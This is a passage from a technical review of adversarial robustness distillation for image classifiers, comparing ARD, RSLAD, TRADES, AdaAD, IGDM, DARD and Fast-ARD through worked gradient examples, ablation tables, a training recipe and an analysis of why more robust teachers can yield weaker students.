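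Zi and colleagues present RSLAD as replacing the hard labels that remain in ARD. The general ARD formula includes hard labels, but its outer loss has none when α = 1. Compared with that version, RSLAD adds a term on clean images and lowers the temperature. Zi and colleagues say they followed the original settings for ARD, so their comparison probably measures the effect of these two changes.

Their ablation separates the outer loss from the attack by training ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each combination of the two. With ARD's attack, switching to RSLAD's outer loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.70% to 49.94%, too small a difference to mean much. With RSLAD's attack, the same switch raised it from 50.35% to 51.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.70% to 83.38%. RSLAD's outer loss seems to help mainly when the attack also uses soft labels.

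"Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation" also describes a steady progression from plain adversarial training (no distillation) through TRADES (self-distillation) to ARD (full distillation), and attributes much of it to distillation. For MobileNetV2, accuracy under AutoAttack rises in that order: 46.32%, 47.17% and 48.34%. For ResNet-18 the figures are 45.83%, 49.23% and 49.19%, so the outside teacher gave no improvement over TRADES until RSLAD changed the loss and the attack.

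### A worked example

A single image with three classes shows how the targets differ. Class 1 is correct. The probabilities are:

- Student on the attacked image: (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the attack has succeeded
- Student on the clean image: (0.9, 0.08, 0.02)
- Robust teacher on the clean image: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)

At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits on the attacked image is the student's probability for that class minus the target probability. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a logit goes up when its gradient is negative.

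| Target for the attacked image | Target probabilities | Loss | Gradient on the attacked logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label (plain adversarial training) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.916 | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Student's own clean prediction (TRADES) | (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.551 | (−0.5, 0.42, 0.08) |
| Teacher's clean prediction (ARD at t = 1, RSLAD) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.208 | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) |

All three targets raise the student's probability for class 1 and lower it for class 2. Training on the hard label keeps raising class 1 until the student gives it a probability of 1 under attack, which a small network may be unable to do, while training on the teacher's probabilities stops at 0.7. The teacher's target also leaves class 3 unchanged, because the student's 0.1 already matches it, whereas the other two targets lower class 3.

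The target TRADES uses here is closer to the hard label than to the teacher's prediction. That target is the student's own prediction on the clean image, which is so confident that it is almost a hard label.

The teacher's row has the smallest loss because its target is nearest to the student's current, incorrect prediction, so the size of the loss does not measure how well the student is doing. Comparing loss values between methods is therefore uninformative, though comparing gradients is fine.

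### The gradient into the clean prediction

With a fixed teacher, the KL term on the attacked image changes only the student's attacked prediction. In TRADES the target also comes from the network being trained, so the same term sends a second gradient into the clean prediction. If p is the clean prediction and q the attacked one, the gradient with respect to clean logit j is

pⱼ · (log(pⱼ/qⱼ) − KL(p || q))

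In the example, this is (0.234, −0.191, −0.043). The first entry is positive, so training lowers the clean logit of the correct class and raises the other two. TRADES reduces the disagreement between the two predictions by making the attacked prediction more confident in class 1 and the clean prediction less confident.

The cross-entropy term has the opposite effect, but its gradient on the clean image is small, (−0.1, 0.08, 0.02), because the student already gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. The two gradients on the class 1 logit cancel at β ≈ 0.43. At β = 6, a common setting, the total gradient on that logit is about 1.3, so the net effect is to make the clean prediction less confident. The clean and attacked predictions depend on the same weights, so the actual change after an update also depends on how the network links them. But the direction is consistent with the fall in clean accuracy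 as β rises.

Swapping the KL arguments makes the attacked prediction the target and strengthens the effect. The gradient on the clean logits becomes (0.5, −0.42, −0.08), more than twice as large.

Replacing the KL divergence with cross-entropy leaves the gradients unchanged when the teacher is fixed, but changes them in TRADES, because the target's entropy there depends on the weights. If the example used cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the target, the gradient on the clean logits would be about (−0.009, −0.019, 0.028), and the pressure to become less confident would almost disappear.

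RSLAD also lowers clean confidence, but it does so by moving the student's clean prediction towards the teacher's. Its clean term has the gradient S(x) − T(x), which is (0.2, −0.12, −0.08) in the example, so the student's 0.9 falls towards the teacher's 0.7 and stops there. TRADES instead moves the clean prediction towards the student's own mistake under attack. ARD with α = 1 has no explicit term for the clean image.

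### The decoupled KL loss

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) and its successor, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), examine the difference between the two gradients. Both papers show that the KL loss has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses, one for each of its arguments.

Let Δmⱼₖ be the gap between the target's logits for classes j and k, let Δnⱼₖ be the same gap for the other prediction, and let p and q be the corresponding probabilities. The decoupled loss is

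¼ · Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖ · (Δmⱼₖ − Δnⱼₖ)² − Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

The first term is a weighted squared error between logit gaps. The code treats Δn and the weights pⱼpₖ as constants here, so this term trains only the target. The second term is a cross-entropy with soft labels. Here the code treats p as a constant, so this term trains only the other prediction.

The worked example confirms the equivalence. For classes 1 and 2, the logit gap is 2.42 on the clean image and −0.22 on the attacked one, a difference of 2.64. The weight is 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and multiplying it by the difference gives 0.190. For classes 1 and 3, the difference is 2.42, the weight is 0.018 and the product is 0.044. The two products add up to the 0.234 found above.

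In distillation the teacher is fixed, so the squared-error part has no effect and only the cross-entropy trains the student. Cui and colleagues regard this as a loss of useful training signal. They therefore let the squared error train the student's logits as well, which they call breaking the asymmetry. With the teacher in the example, this adds a gradient of about (−0.246, 0.225, 0.021) to the existing (−0.3, 0.3, 0), making the total nearly twice as large and leaving its direction almost unchanged.

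Two further changes affect the weights pⱼpₖ. The first raises them to the power 0.4, which makes them more even. With the example's teacher, the weight for classes 1 and 2 falls from seven times the weight for classes 2 and 3 to 2.2 times. The second computes the weights from information about the whole class rather than from the prediction for one image, which may be wrong if the image is difficult.

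The table gives their ablation. The adversarial training results are for CIFAR-100, and the distillation results are for ordinary distillation on clean ImageNet images.

| Loss | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Ordinary distillation, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% | 71.03% |
| Decoupled KL (same gradients) | 62.54% | 30.20% | 71.03% |
| + squared error trains both predictions | 62.69% | 30.42% | 71.60% |
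| + evened-out weights | 64.15% | 31.70% | 71.80% |
| + weights per class | 65.76% | 31.91% | 71.91% |

The first two rows use losses with identical gradients, so the differences between them (0.33 points clean, 0.09 robust) roughly indicate the noise. Breaking the asymmetry gained only 0.22 points of robust accuracy over the second row, hardly more than the noise. Most of the improvement in adversarial training came from evening out the weights. In ordinary distillation, where the squared error had previously had no effect, breaking the asymmetry gave the largest single gain.

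The ablation does not include a fixed robust teacher with attacked inputs, the combination that matters most for a robust student. The extra gradient may well help there, but the gain in ordinary distillation is only indirect evidence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), by other researchers, uses the 2024 version of the loss in adversarial training to fine-tune networks that are already robust, with attacks that maximise the same loss over ten steps.

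### Between a moving target and a fixed one

The target in TRADES changes with every weight update, and the target in ARD never changes. A slowly updated self-teacher lies between the two. The training program keeps a second copy of the network, with weights θ̄, and after each update of the main weights θ it sets

θ̄ ← m · θ̄ + (1 − m) · θ

The copy provides the soft labels, and no gradient passes into it. With m = 0 it is the current network, and with m = 1 it never changes. With m = 0.999 it is roughly an average over the last thousand updates. Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification, a method from 2024, takes its soft labels from such a slowly updated copy.

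When the target comes from a copy of the student that is held fixed during each update, the matching loss sends no gradient through the clean prediction. This also avoids training a separate teacher. However, the copy is only as large as the student and has learned little early in training, so it cannot pass on what only a larger network has learned.

Other methods combine the two kinds of target. IAD mixes the fixed teacher's label with the student's own clean prediction, in proportions that depend on how reliable the teacher is on each image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses the TRADES term for labelled images, but for unlabelled images it replaces the network's own clean prediction with that of a fixed network with ordinary, non-robust training.

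An experiment by Zi and colleagues partly separates the benefit of a fixed teacher from the benefit of a larger one. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, froze it, and used it as the RSLAD teacher for a second ResNet-18. The teacher had 49.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and the student 50.75%. With a WRN-34-10 teacher, the student reached 51.49%.

Longer training explains little of the difference between the RSLAD students, which trained for 300 epochs, and the original TRADES network, which trained for 100. When TRADES trained for 300 epochs, its best checkpoint reached only 49.50%. Compared with that result, distilling from a same-size teacher gains 1.25 points, and distilling from the large teacher gains 2. The attack changed along with the target, so not all of the 1.25 points can be attributed to using a fixed teacher. Someone without a large robust network could still expect to get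 more than half of the gain by training the small one twice.

### Which soft labels help?

Soft labels might help just because they are soft, and a robust teacher would then be unnecessary. Zi and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with RSLAD on CIFAR-10 and changing only the source of the labels. The first source was label smoothing, which uses no teacher. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the correct class and spreads it over the others, in the same way for every image. The second source was an ordinarily trained network, and the third was the usual TRADES-trained WRN-34-10.

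| Source of soft labels | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Non-robust teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Plain adversarial training with hard labels scored 45.83% at its best checkpoint, two points below label smoothing. Labels from the robust teacher beat smoothed labels by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and by 7.4 at the last. The robust teacher also almost eliminated robust overfitting, which smoothing did not prevent. The softness of the labels therefore explains at most a small part of the benefit.

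The student of the non-robust teacher did three points worse than plain adversarial training, which is harder to explain. Zi and colleagues observe that this teacher's probabilities are concentrated on the correct class, so its labels should behave much like hard labels. Perhaps the small probabilities that a non-robust network gives to incorrect classes depend on the brittle patterns that attackers exploit, and matching those probabilities makes the student easier to attack.

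The difference could also come from the rest of the method. RSLAD includes clean images in its training loss, which plain adversarial training does not, and it uses the soft labels to generate the attacks as well as to update the student. Running RSLAD with hard labels in every term would separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include that run. The conclusion that robust labels are better than the other two still holds, because all three runs share the same procedure.

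The robust labels can also come from a teacher trained without TRADES. Zi and colleagues used one trained with plain adversarial training plus adversarial weight perturbation, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Its student scored 51.62% under AutoAttack, practically the same as the student of the TRADES teacher.

A robust teacher can also label the attacked image instead of the clean one, which would bring the student closer to mimicking the teacher throughout the box. When Zi and colleagues replaced T(x) with T(x′) as the target for S(x′), without changing the attack or the clean term, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.49% to 51.26% and clean accuracy from 83.38% to 82.95%. The choice hardly matters for the outer loss, but using T(x′) to generate the attack did more damage.

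### Choosing α

The symbol α means something different in each method. In ARD, it balances the teacher term against the hard-label term. Goldblum and colleagues recommend a default of 1 but found lower values useful on harder classification tasks. Hard labels probably reduce robustness less here than in clean-input distillation, because the teacher term trains the student directly on attacked images. In clean-input distillation, giving hard labels a few per cent of the weight removed most of the robustness.

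In RSLAD, α weights the loss on attacked images against the loss on clean ones, and both terms use the teacher's soft labels. Zi and colleagues varied the ratio α/(1 − α) for a ResNet-18 student. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose quickly until the ratio reached 1, then fluctuated around 55.9%, with the best result at a ratio of 5 (α ≈ 0.83). Any α from 0.5 upwards seems reasonable if robustness is the aim, so there is little reason to spend much time tuning it.

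### Choosing the temperature

Temperature changes what the student matches in the teacher's output. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the KL loss moves towards matching logits as the temperature rises and towards matching only the predicted label as the temperature approaches zero. It also found that matching logits generally gave better students in ordinary distillation.

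In the worked example, raising the temperature from 1 to 30 and including the factor t² changes the gradient on the attacked logits from (−0.3, 0.3, 0) to about (−0.23, 0.27, −0.04). The factor t² keeps the overall size similar. But class 3 now has a nonzero gradient, even though the teacher and student both give it a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1. At a high temperature, the loss compares each logit with the average of the others, and relative to that average, the student's logit for class 3 is slightly lower than the teacher's.

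Zi and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 because they found that robust soft labels made a higher one unnecessary. This is plausible, since adversarial training tends to leave a network less confident. The student can learn how the teacher ranks the other classes when the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, but at 0.999 the other probabilities are so small that a higher temperature is needed to make them useful.

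A high temperature makes hard labels harder to fit if it is also applied to the hard-label term. In the standard distillation loss of Hinton and colleagues, which *LTD* (2021) restates, the hard-label term uses a temperature of 1 and only the teacher term uses a different one. The printed ARD formula divides the logits by t in both terms. With ten classes and t = 30, the student would need a gap of about 132 between the correct logit and the others to give the correct class a probability of 0.9, compared with 4.4 at a temperature of 1.

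Training towards such large gaps would encourage the inflated logits that made defensive distillation look robust when it was not. The problem does not arise when α = 1. For lower values, computing the hard-label term at a temperature of 1 is safer, but it also changes the balance between the two terms, so a value of α copied from the ARD paper may need retuning.

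## Generating the training attacks

A student can get much of its robustness from the training attacks alone. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distill an ordinarily trained, non-robust ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2 student, which reached 44.61% accuracy under PGD-20. With a robust ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student reached 50.22%. Distillation from a non-robust teacher on clean images had given the student no robustness.

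All the methods below attack the student with PGD during training, usually for ten steps. They differ in the loss that the attack is meant to increase. This loss determines which of the student's errors end up in the training data and how often the teacher has to run.

### What the attack maximises

ARD's attack maximises the cross-entropy CE(y, S(x′)), so it searches for the input on which the student gives the correct class the lowest probability, without using the teacher. The outer loss still needs the teacher's predictions for clean images, but Goldblum and colleagues note that one can compute and store these in advance. With random flips and crops that shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, as is usual, every image has 162 versions. Storing ten numbers for each version of the CIFAR-10 training set takes only about 320 MB, but computing them takes 162 teacher passes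 per image, compared with 200 in a normal 200-epoch run. Storage is therefore useful mainly when several students share a teacher.

RSLAD's attack maximises KL(T(x) || S(x′)), so it searches for the input x′ on which the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's prediction on the clean input x. This needs one teacher pass per image, and the outer loss reuses the result. The main equation in Zi and colleagues' paper misprints x′ as x inside the maximisation, which would leave the attack no input to vary. Their summary of losses has the correct x′.

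According to Lee and Chung's comparison of methods, AdaAD, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, maximises KL(T(x′) || S(x′)) to find the input on which the two networks disagree most. Because the teacher's prediction changes with x′, the teacher has to run at every attack step, and the gradient has to pass back through both networks. AdaAD also uses this divergence as its outer loss.

The three-class example from the previous section shows how these attacks can select different inputs. Class 1 is correct, and the teacher's clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose the attacks can reach three inputs, A, B and C. The last three columns give the loss that each method's attack is designed to increase.

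| Input | Student's prediction | Teacher's prediction | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| B | (0.42, 0.48, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Suppose the student misclassifies two perturbed versions of the same input, A and B. ARD's attack scores A slightly higher than B. AdaAD's attack scores B much higher than A, because the teacher still classifies B correctly and the student can learn from its output, whereas on A the teacher does as badly as the student.

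The student classifies input C correctly and with great confidence, yet C has the highest loss of the three inputs under both RSLAD and AdaAD. KL divergence grows whenever the student moves away from the teacher, including when it becomes surer than the teacher of the right answer. An attack on a KL loss can therefore use its steps to make the student more confident, which no real attacker would want. This may waste training effort, but it may also do some good by stopping the student from becoming much more confident than its teacher.

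### How much the attack matters

In the ablation by Zi and colleagues, replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's raised the ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.70% to 50.35%. Replacing only the outer loss raised it to 49.94%, and replacing both raised it to 51.49%. The joint gain of 1.79 points is about twice the sum of the separate gains. Differences between random seeds could account for the separate gains, but the joint gain is too large for that explanation. When Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students with three seeds each, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.34 and 0.53 points for ARD and RSLAD.

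The extra gain likely comes from RSLAD using the same divergence in its attack and its outer loss. The attack then searches for the inputs with the highest training loss, as the min-max formulation of adversarial training requires. ARD generates its attacks by maximising cross-entropy, then minimises a different loss on them.

Goldblum and colleagues had already tried a KL attack in ARD and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. This result conflicts less with RSLAD's than it seems to, because the gain from RSLAD's attack is small. With ARD's outer loss, the attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.35 to 0.63 points under the two versions of PGD-20 that Zi and colleagues used, so a single comparison could easily fail to show the effect. The temperature may also matter. RSLAD uses a temperature of 1, while ARD used 30 on CIFAR-10. If ARD's KL attack also used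 30, the two attacks were maximising rather different quantities.

Studies disagree more sharply about AdaAD's approach. Zi and colleagues tested a similar one by using T(x′) in RSLAD. Using it only in the outer loss made little difference, but using it in the attack as well lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.83% and clean accuracy to 79.04%. Lee and Chung found the opposite when they distilled 15 robust teachers into ResNet-18 students. With every teacher, AdaAD beat RSLAD under AutoAttack, by an average of 1.5 points, and RSLAD beat ARD, by an average of 2.4 points.

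The result with 15 teachers is the stronger evidence, but it does not explain the earlier failure. Zi and colleagues may have treated T(x′) as a constant within each attack step, in which case the attack would ignore how the teacher's prediction changes with the input. Their version also kept RSLAD's loss on clean images. Anyone implementing AdaAD should at least check that gradients with respect to the input pass through both networks.

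### What the attack costs

Lee and Chung also measured training speed and peak memory on CIFAR-10 with an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The table shows the time for 200 epochs, calculated from their speeds. The last row is for the attack from their own method, SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation). This attack approximates AdaAD's.

| Method | Teacher passes during a ten-step attack | Time for 200 epochs | Peak memory |
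|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | None | 11 hours | 4.7 GB |
| RSLAD | One forward, shared with the outer loss | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
| AdaAD | Ten forward, ten backward | 163 hours | 26.8 GB |
| SAAD | One forward, one backward | 41 hours | 26.3 GB |

AdaAD takes almost a week, about nine times as long as RSLAD. It also needs far more memory, because a backward pass through the teacher must store the activations of all its layers. The RTX 2080 Ti that Goldblum and colleagues used has 11 GB of memory, too little to run AdaAD at this batch size. ARD and RSLAD both use one teacher prediction per image, so the gap between them is harder to explain from their losses and probably comes from the implementation.

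SAAD's attack saves time by assuming that a robust teacher is nearly linear close to the image. Before the attack starts, it computes the teacher's logits at x and the gradient g of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels. At each step it estimates the correct logit at x′ = x + δ as

ℓ_y(x′) ≈ ℓ_y(x) + λ · ⟨g, δ⟩

where ⟨g, δ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and λ is a weight. It leaves the other logits at their clean values, applies the softmax, and uses the result in place of T(x′). Lee and Chung report that this is almost four times as fast as AdaAD, with comparable robustness. One of their equations linearises the student instead of the teacher, so implementers should follow the printed algorithm.

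RSLAD's attack seems the best starting point for most people. AdaAD's extra 1.5 points are worthwhile for someone who trains one student and can spare a large graphics card for a week.

### Matching gradients indirectly: IGDM

IGDM (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2025) uses the attack to compare the input gradients of teacher and student. Unlike gradient matching on clean images, it does not have to differentiate through a gradient, because it obtains similar information from ordinary outputs.

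Let z(x) be a network's logits and J its Jacobian at x, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If the network is roughly linear near x, then

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

z(x − δ) ≈ z(x) − Jδ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

z(x + δ) − z(x − δ) ≈ 2Jδ

The left side needs only two forward passes. If teacher and student have the same difference, their logits change at the same rate in the direction δ. Subtracting also removes the approximation's largest error term, which comes from the curvature of the network and is the same in both lines.

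IGDM adds this comparison to the outer loss of another method, with a weight α:

outer loss + α · KL(T(x + δ) − T(x − δ) || S(x + δ) − S(x − δ))

Lee and Chung's comparison of methods gives this form, which is undefined as written because differences between probabilities can be negative. They describe the method as matching differences between logits, so the code presumably applies a softmax to those differences first. Their own loss uses the one-sided difference between x + δ and x, which approximates Jδ instead of 2Jδ and does not cancel the curvature term.

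Matching this difference constrains only ten numbers per image, one for each class, while the Jacobian has 30,720 entries, so the full Jacobians can still differ. But δ comes from the attack, so these numbers describe the direction in which the student is weakest, and that direction changes during training. The two-sided difference is also meaningful when the network is not linear, because it equals exactly twice the average slope in the direction δ along the line from x − δ to x + δ. This is an advantage over matching gradients at x alone.

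Lee and Chung combine IGDM with AdaAD, which uses the same attack. Across their 15 CIFAR-10 teachers, adding IGDM raised AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4 points on average and never lowered it. On CIFAR-100, with a WRN-70-16 teacher, it raised robust accuracy from 23.15% to 24.81% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.57% to 56.36%. The weight α was 1 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, so it needs tuning for each dataset. IGDM's extra passes slow AdaAD training by only about 5%.

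### Changing PGD itself: DARD

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, modify PGD. They start from SegPGD, an attack on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Their version divides the loss into a part for correctly classified images and a part for misclassified ones:

loss = (1 − λ) · loss on correct images + λ · loss on misclassified images, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The attack therefore begins with the images the network still classifies correctly, and λ rises towards 0.5.

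This weighting makes sense for segmentation, where one perturbation affects thousands of pixel predictions and the weights determine which of them it targets. In image classification, each image has its own perturbation. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when an image's loss is multiplied by a positive number. The weights therefore make no difference after the first step, as long as the network processes each image independently. In the first step λ is zero, so images that the student already misclassifies do not change.

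Any larger effect would have to come from the other change, the Dice loss, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions in segmentation. Zou and colleagues do not give their formula for classification. For a single image, the simplest form of the Dice loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is p times the gradient of the cross-entropy, so its sign is again the same. If they used this form, their attack is nearly identical to PGD, and the better balance of clean and robust accuracy they report over ordinary 20-step PGD would need another explanation, such as random variation.

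DARD also changes the soft label to the average of the teacher's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and trains the student only on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained with DARD reached 83.56% clean accuracy and 47.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.01% and 45.78% for ARD in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 23.44% for DARD and 21.54% for ARD. Adding clean images to the student's training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 85.88% but lowered robust accuracy to 42.58%.

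These results are hard to compare with others. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its standard CIFAR form has under a million parameters, fewer than a tenth of the student's. Zou and colleagues also did not test RSLAD, whose ResNet-18 student scored 51.49% with a much larger teacher. DARD's results are therefore weak evidence for using a new attack, though the averaged label may be worth trying with a stronger teacher.

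### Cheaper attacks: Fast-ARD and fewer steps

Most of the time in ARD goes on the attack. Fast-ARD, by Goldblum and colleagues, adapts "free" adversarial training, which reuses each backward pass for two purposes. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous one.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients with respect to both the pixels and the weights.
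3. Use the pixel gradient to move δ by one step, and the weight gradient to update the student.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times, then move on to the next batch.

Training uses each image m times per epoch and runs for 200/m epochs, so each image still contributes to 200 weight updates. The attack gets stronger over the m repeats, although the student changes between them.

The description leaves unclear which loss the Fast-ARD attack maximises. The printed algorithm maximises cross-entropy in the attack and minimises the ARD loss in the update, but one backward pass cannot give the gradients of both. Fast-ARD takes hardly longer than distillation on clean images, which suggests that the code does use a single pass. If so, the attack probably maximises the ARD loss.

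In the table every student is a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, and the ARD and Fast-ARD students have a TRADES WRN-34-10 as teacher.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training, m = 4 | 82.63% | 23.13% | not reported |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 83.51% | 37.07% | 5.15 hours |
| Free adversarial training, m = 8 | 72.30% | 27.96% | not reported |
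| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | 76.38% | 36.85% | 5.10 hours |
| ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% | 41.06 hours |

The teacher adds 14 points to free adversarial training at m = 4, but only 3.5 points to full adversarial training (46.90% to 50.42%). Soft labels seem to help most when the training attack is weak. The gain also holds under a longer attack, since the Fast-ARD student still scored 36.01% under PGD with 1,000 steps.

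Fast-ARD produces a more robust MobileNetV2 than distillation on clean images only when the teacher is the TRADES WideResNet. Goldblum and colleagues write that it beats every MobileNetV2 they distilled on clean images. Their results contradict this, because the clean-distilled student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 38.21% robust accuracy.

Taking fewer attack steps is a less drastic way to save time. With four steps instead of ten, the ARD student had 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy, and with six steps it had 83.38% and 48.35%. The four-step version takes an estimated 19 hours, based on interpolation between the published times. Giving hard labels 5% of the loss weight produced 84.70% clean and 46.28% robust accuracy, almost the same as using four steps, but saved no time, so Goldblum and colleagues recommend cutting steps instead.

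### A complete training recipe

The recipe below is RSLAD with Zi and colleagues' published settings. The temperature is 1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and α has the value that worked best in their tests. The crops and flips follow Goldblum and colleagues. The recipe also includes two common practices that are not part of the published settings. It keeps the student in evaluation mode during the attack, so that the attack does not change its running averages, and it uses held-out training images to choose the checkpoint.

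```
teacher T: WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, weights frozen
student S: ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2, random initial weights
limit = 8/255, step = 2/255, alpha = 5/6
optimiser: SGD, learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9,
           weight decay 0.0002, batch size 128

for epoch = 1 to 300:
    at epochs 215, 260 and 285: divide the learning rate by 10

    for each batch x, with random crops and flips:
        p = T(x)                     # one teacher pass, no gradient

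        # inner maximisation: PGD-10
        set S to evaluation mode
        x' = x + 0.001 * random noise
        repeat 10 times:
            g  = gradient of KL(p || S(x')) with respect to x'
            x' = x' + step * sign(g)
            clip x' to between x - limit and x + limit
            clip x' to between 0 and 1

        # outer minimisation
        set S to training mode
        loss = (1 - alpha) * KL(p || S(x)) + alpha * KL(p || S(x'))
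        update the weights of S to reduce the loss, holding x' fixed

    measure accuracy under PGD-20 on held-out images
    save S if this is the best result so far
```

With these settings, Zi and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 student to 83.40% clean accuracy and 50.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.3 points less robust than their ResNet-18 student. At the speed Lee and Chung measured for RSLAD, 300 epochs take about 27 hours.

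ARD's attack uses the cross-entropy to the correct label in the inner loop instead of KL(p || S(x')). AdaAD replaces p with T(x') in the inner loop, lets the gradient pass through the teacher, and uses KL(T(x') || S(x')) as the whole outer loss.

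## When a more robust teacher gives a weaker student

The recipe's teacher, a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10, has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Anyone can now download networks that score above 70%, but using one of them as the teacher often makes the student worse.

### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues noticed the problem in 2021, when they used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

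| Teacher | Teacher | Student, best checkpoint | Student, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | 50.65% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% | 50.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% | 50.29% |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| WRN-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% | 50.50% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | 50.04% |

The student's accuracy peaks with the WRN-34-10 teacher and then falls, even though the teachers keep getting more robust. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation. They attributed it to very large teachers being too complex for the student to learn from, and recommended a moderately large one. With the three smallest teachers, the student was more robust than its teacher. They took this as a sign that one round of adversarial training doesn't make a network as robust as it could be.

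The evidence for a peak is weak. All six students are within 1.22 points of each other, and the standard deviation between random seeds is about 0.34 points. Changing the teacher from the WRN-34-10 to the WRN-34-20 lowered the student's accuracy under PGD-20 by only 0.09 points. The drop could also come from how the two largest teachers were trained rather than from their size, because Zi and colleagues took those two from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues but trained the four smaller ones with TRADES.

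### Fifteen public teachers

Lee and Chung ran a much larger test in 2025. They distilled each of 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The table uses RobustBench's name for each network, which gives the first author and year of the paper that introduced it. It shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with students trained by RSLAD. Without a teacher, a ResNet-18 reached 46.46% with TRADES and 40.85% with plain adversarial training.

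| Teacher | Network | Parameters | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| Bartoldson 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% | 47.59% |
| Wang 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 47.38% |
| Cui 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| Gowal 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 65.87% | 48.89% |
| Rebuffi 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
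| Gowal 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Huang 2021 | WRN-34-R | 68 million | 62.54% | 49.09% |
| Dai 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 42.28% |
| Sridhar 2021 | WRN-34-15 | 109 million | 60.41% | 49.89% |
| Carmon 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% |
| Gowal 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 13 million | 58.50% | 46.61% |
| Chen 2021 | WRN-34-20 | 185 million | 57.71% | 50.58% |
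| Chen 2021 | WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Sehwag 2021 | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% |

The most robust teacher, at 73.71%, produced a student less robust than one trained with TRADES and no teacher. The best student came from the second-weakest teacher, Chen WRN-34-10, at 56.94%. All six methods produced their best student with this teacher, so the result is not specific to RSLAD.

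A teacher's place on the leaderboard is almost no guide to how robust its student will be. The correlation between teacher and student robust accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 teachers. Weaker teachers are not reliably better, since the weakest of the 15 also produced a poor student.

Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students' average accuracy over the six methods is more than three points above the TRADES baseline, and ineffective if that average is more than three points below. Three teachers are effective (the two Chen networks and the Rebuffi WRN-70-16) and three are ineffective (the Bartoldson WRN-94-16 and the WRN-28-10 networks of Gowal and Dai). The other nine fall in between.

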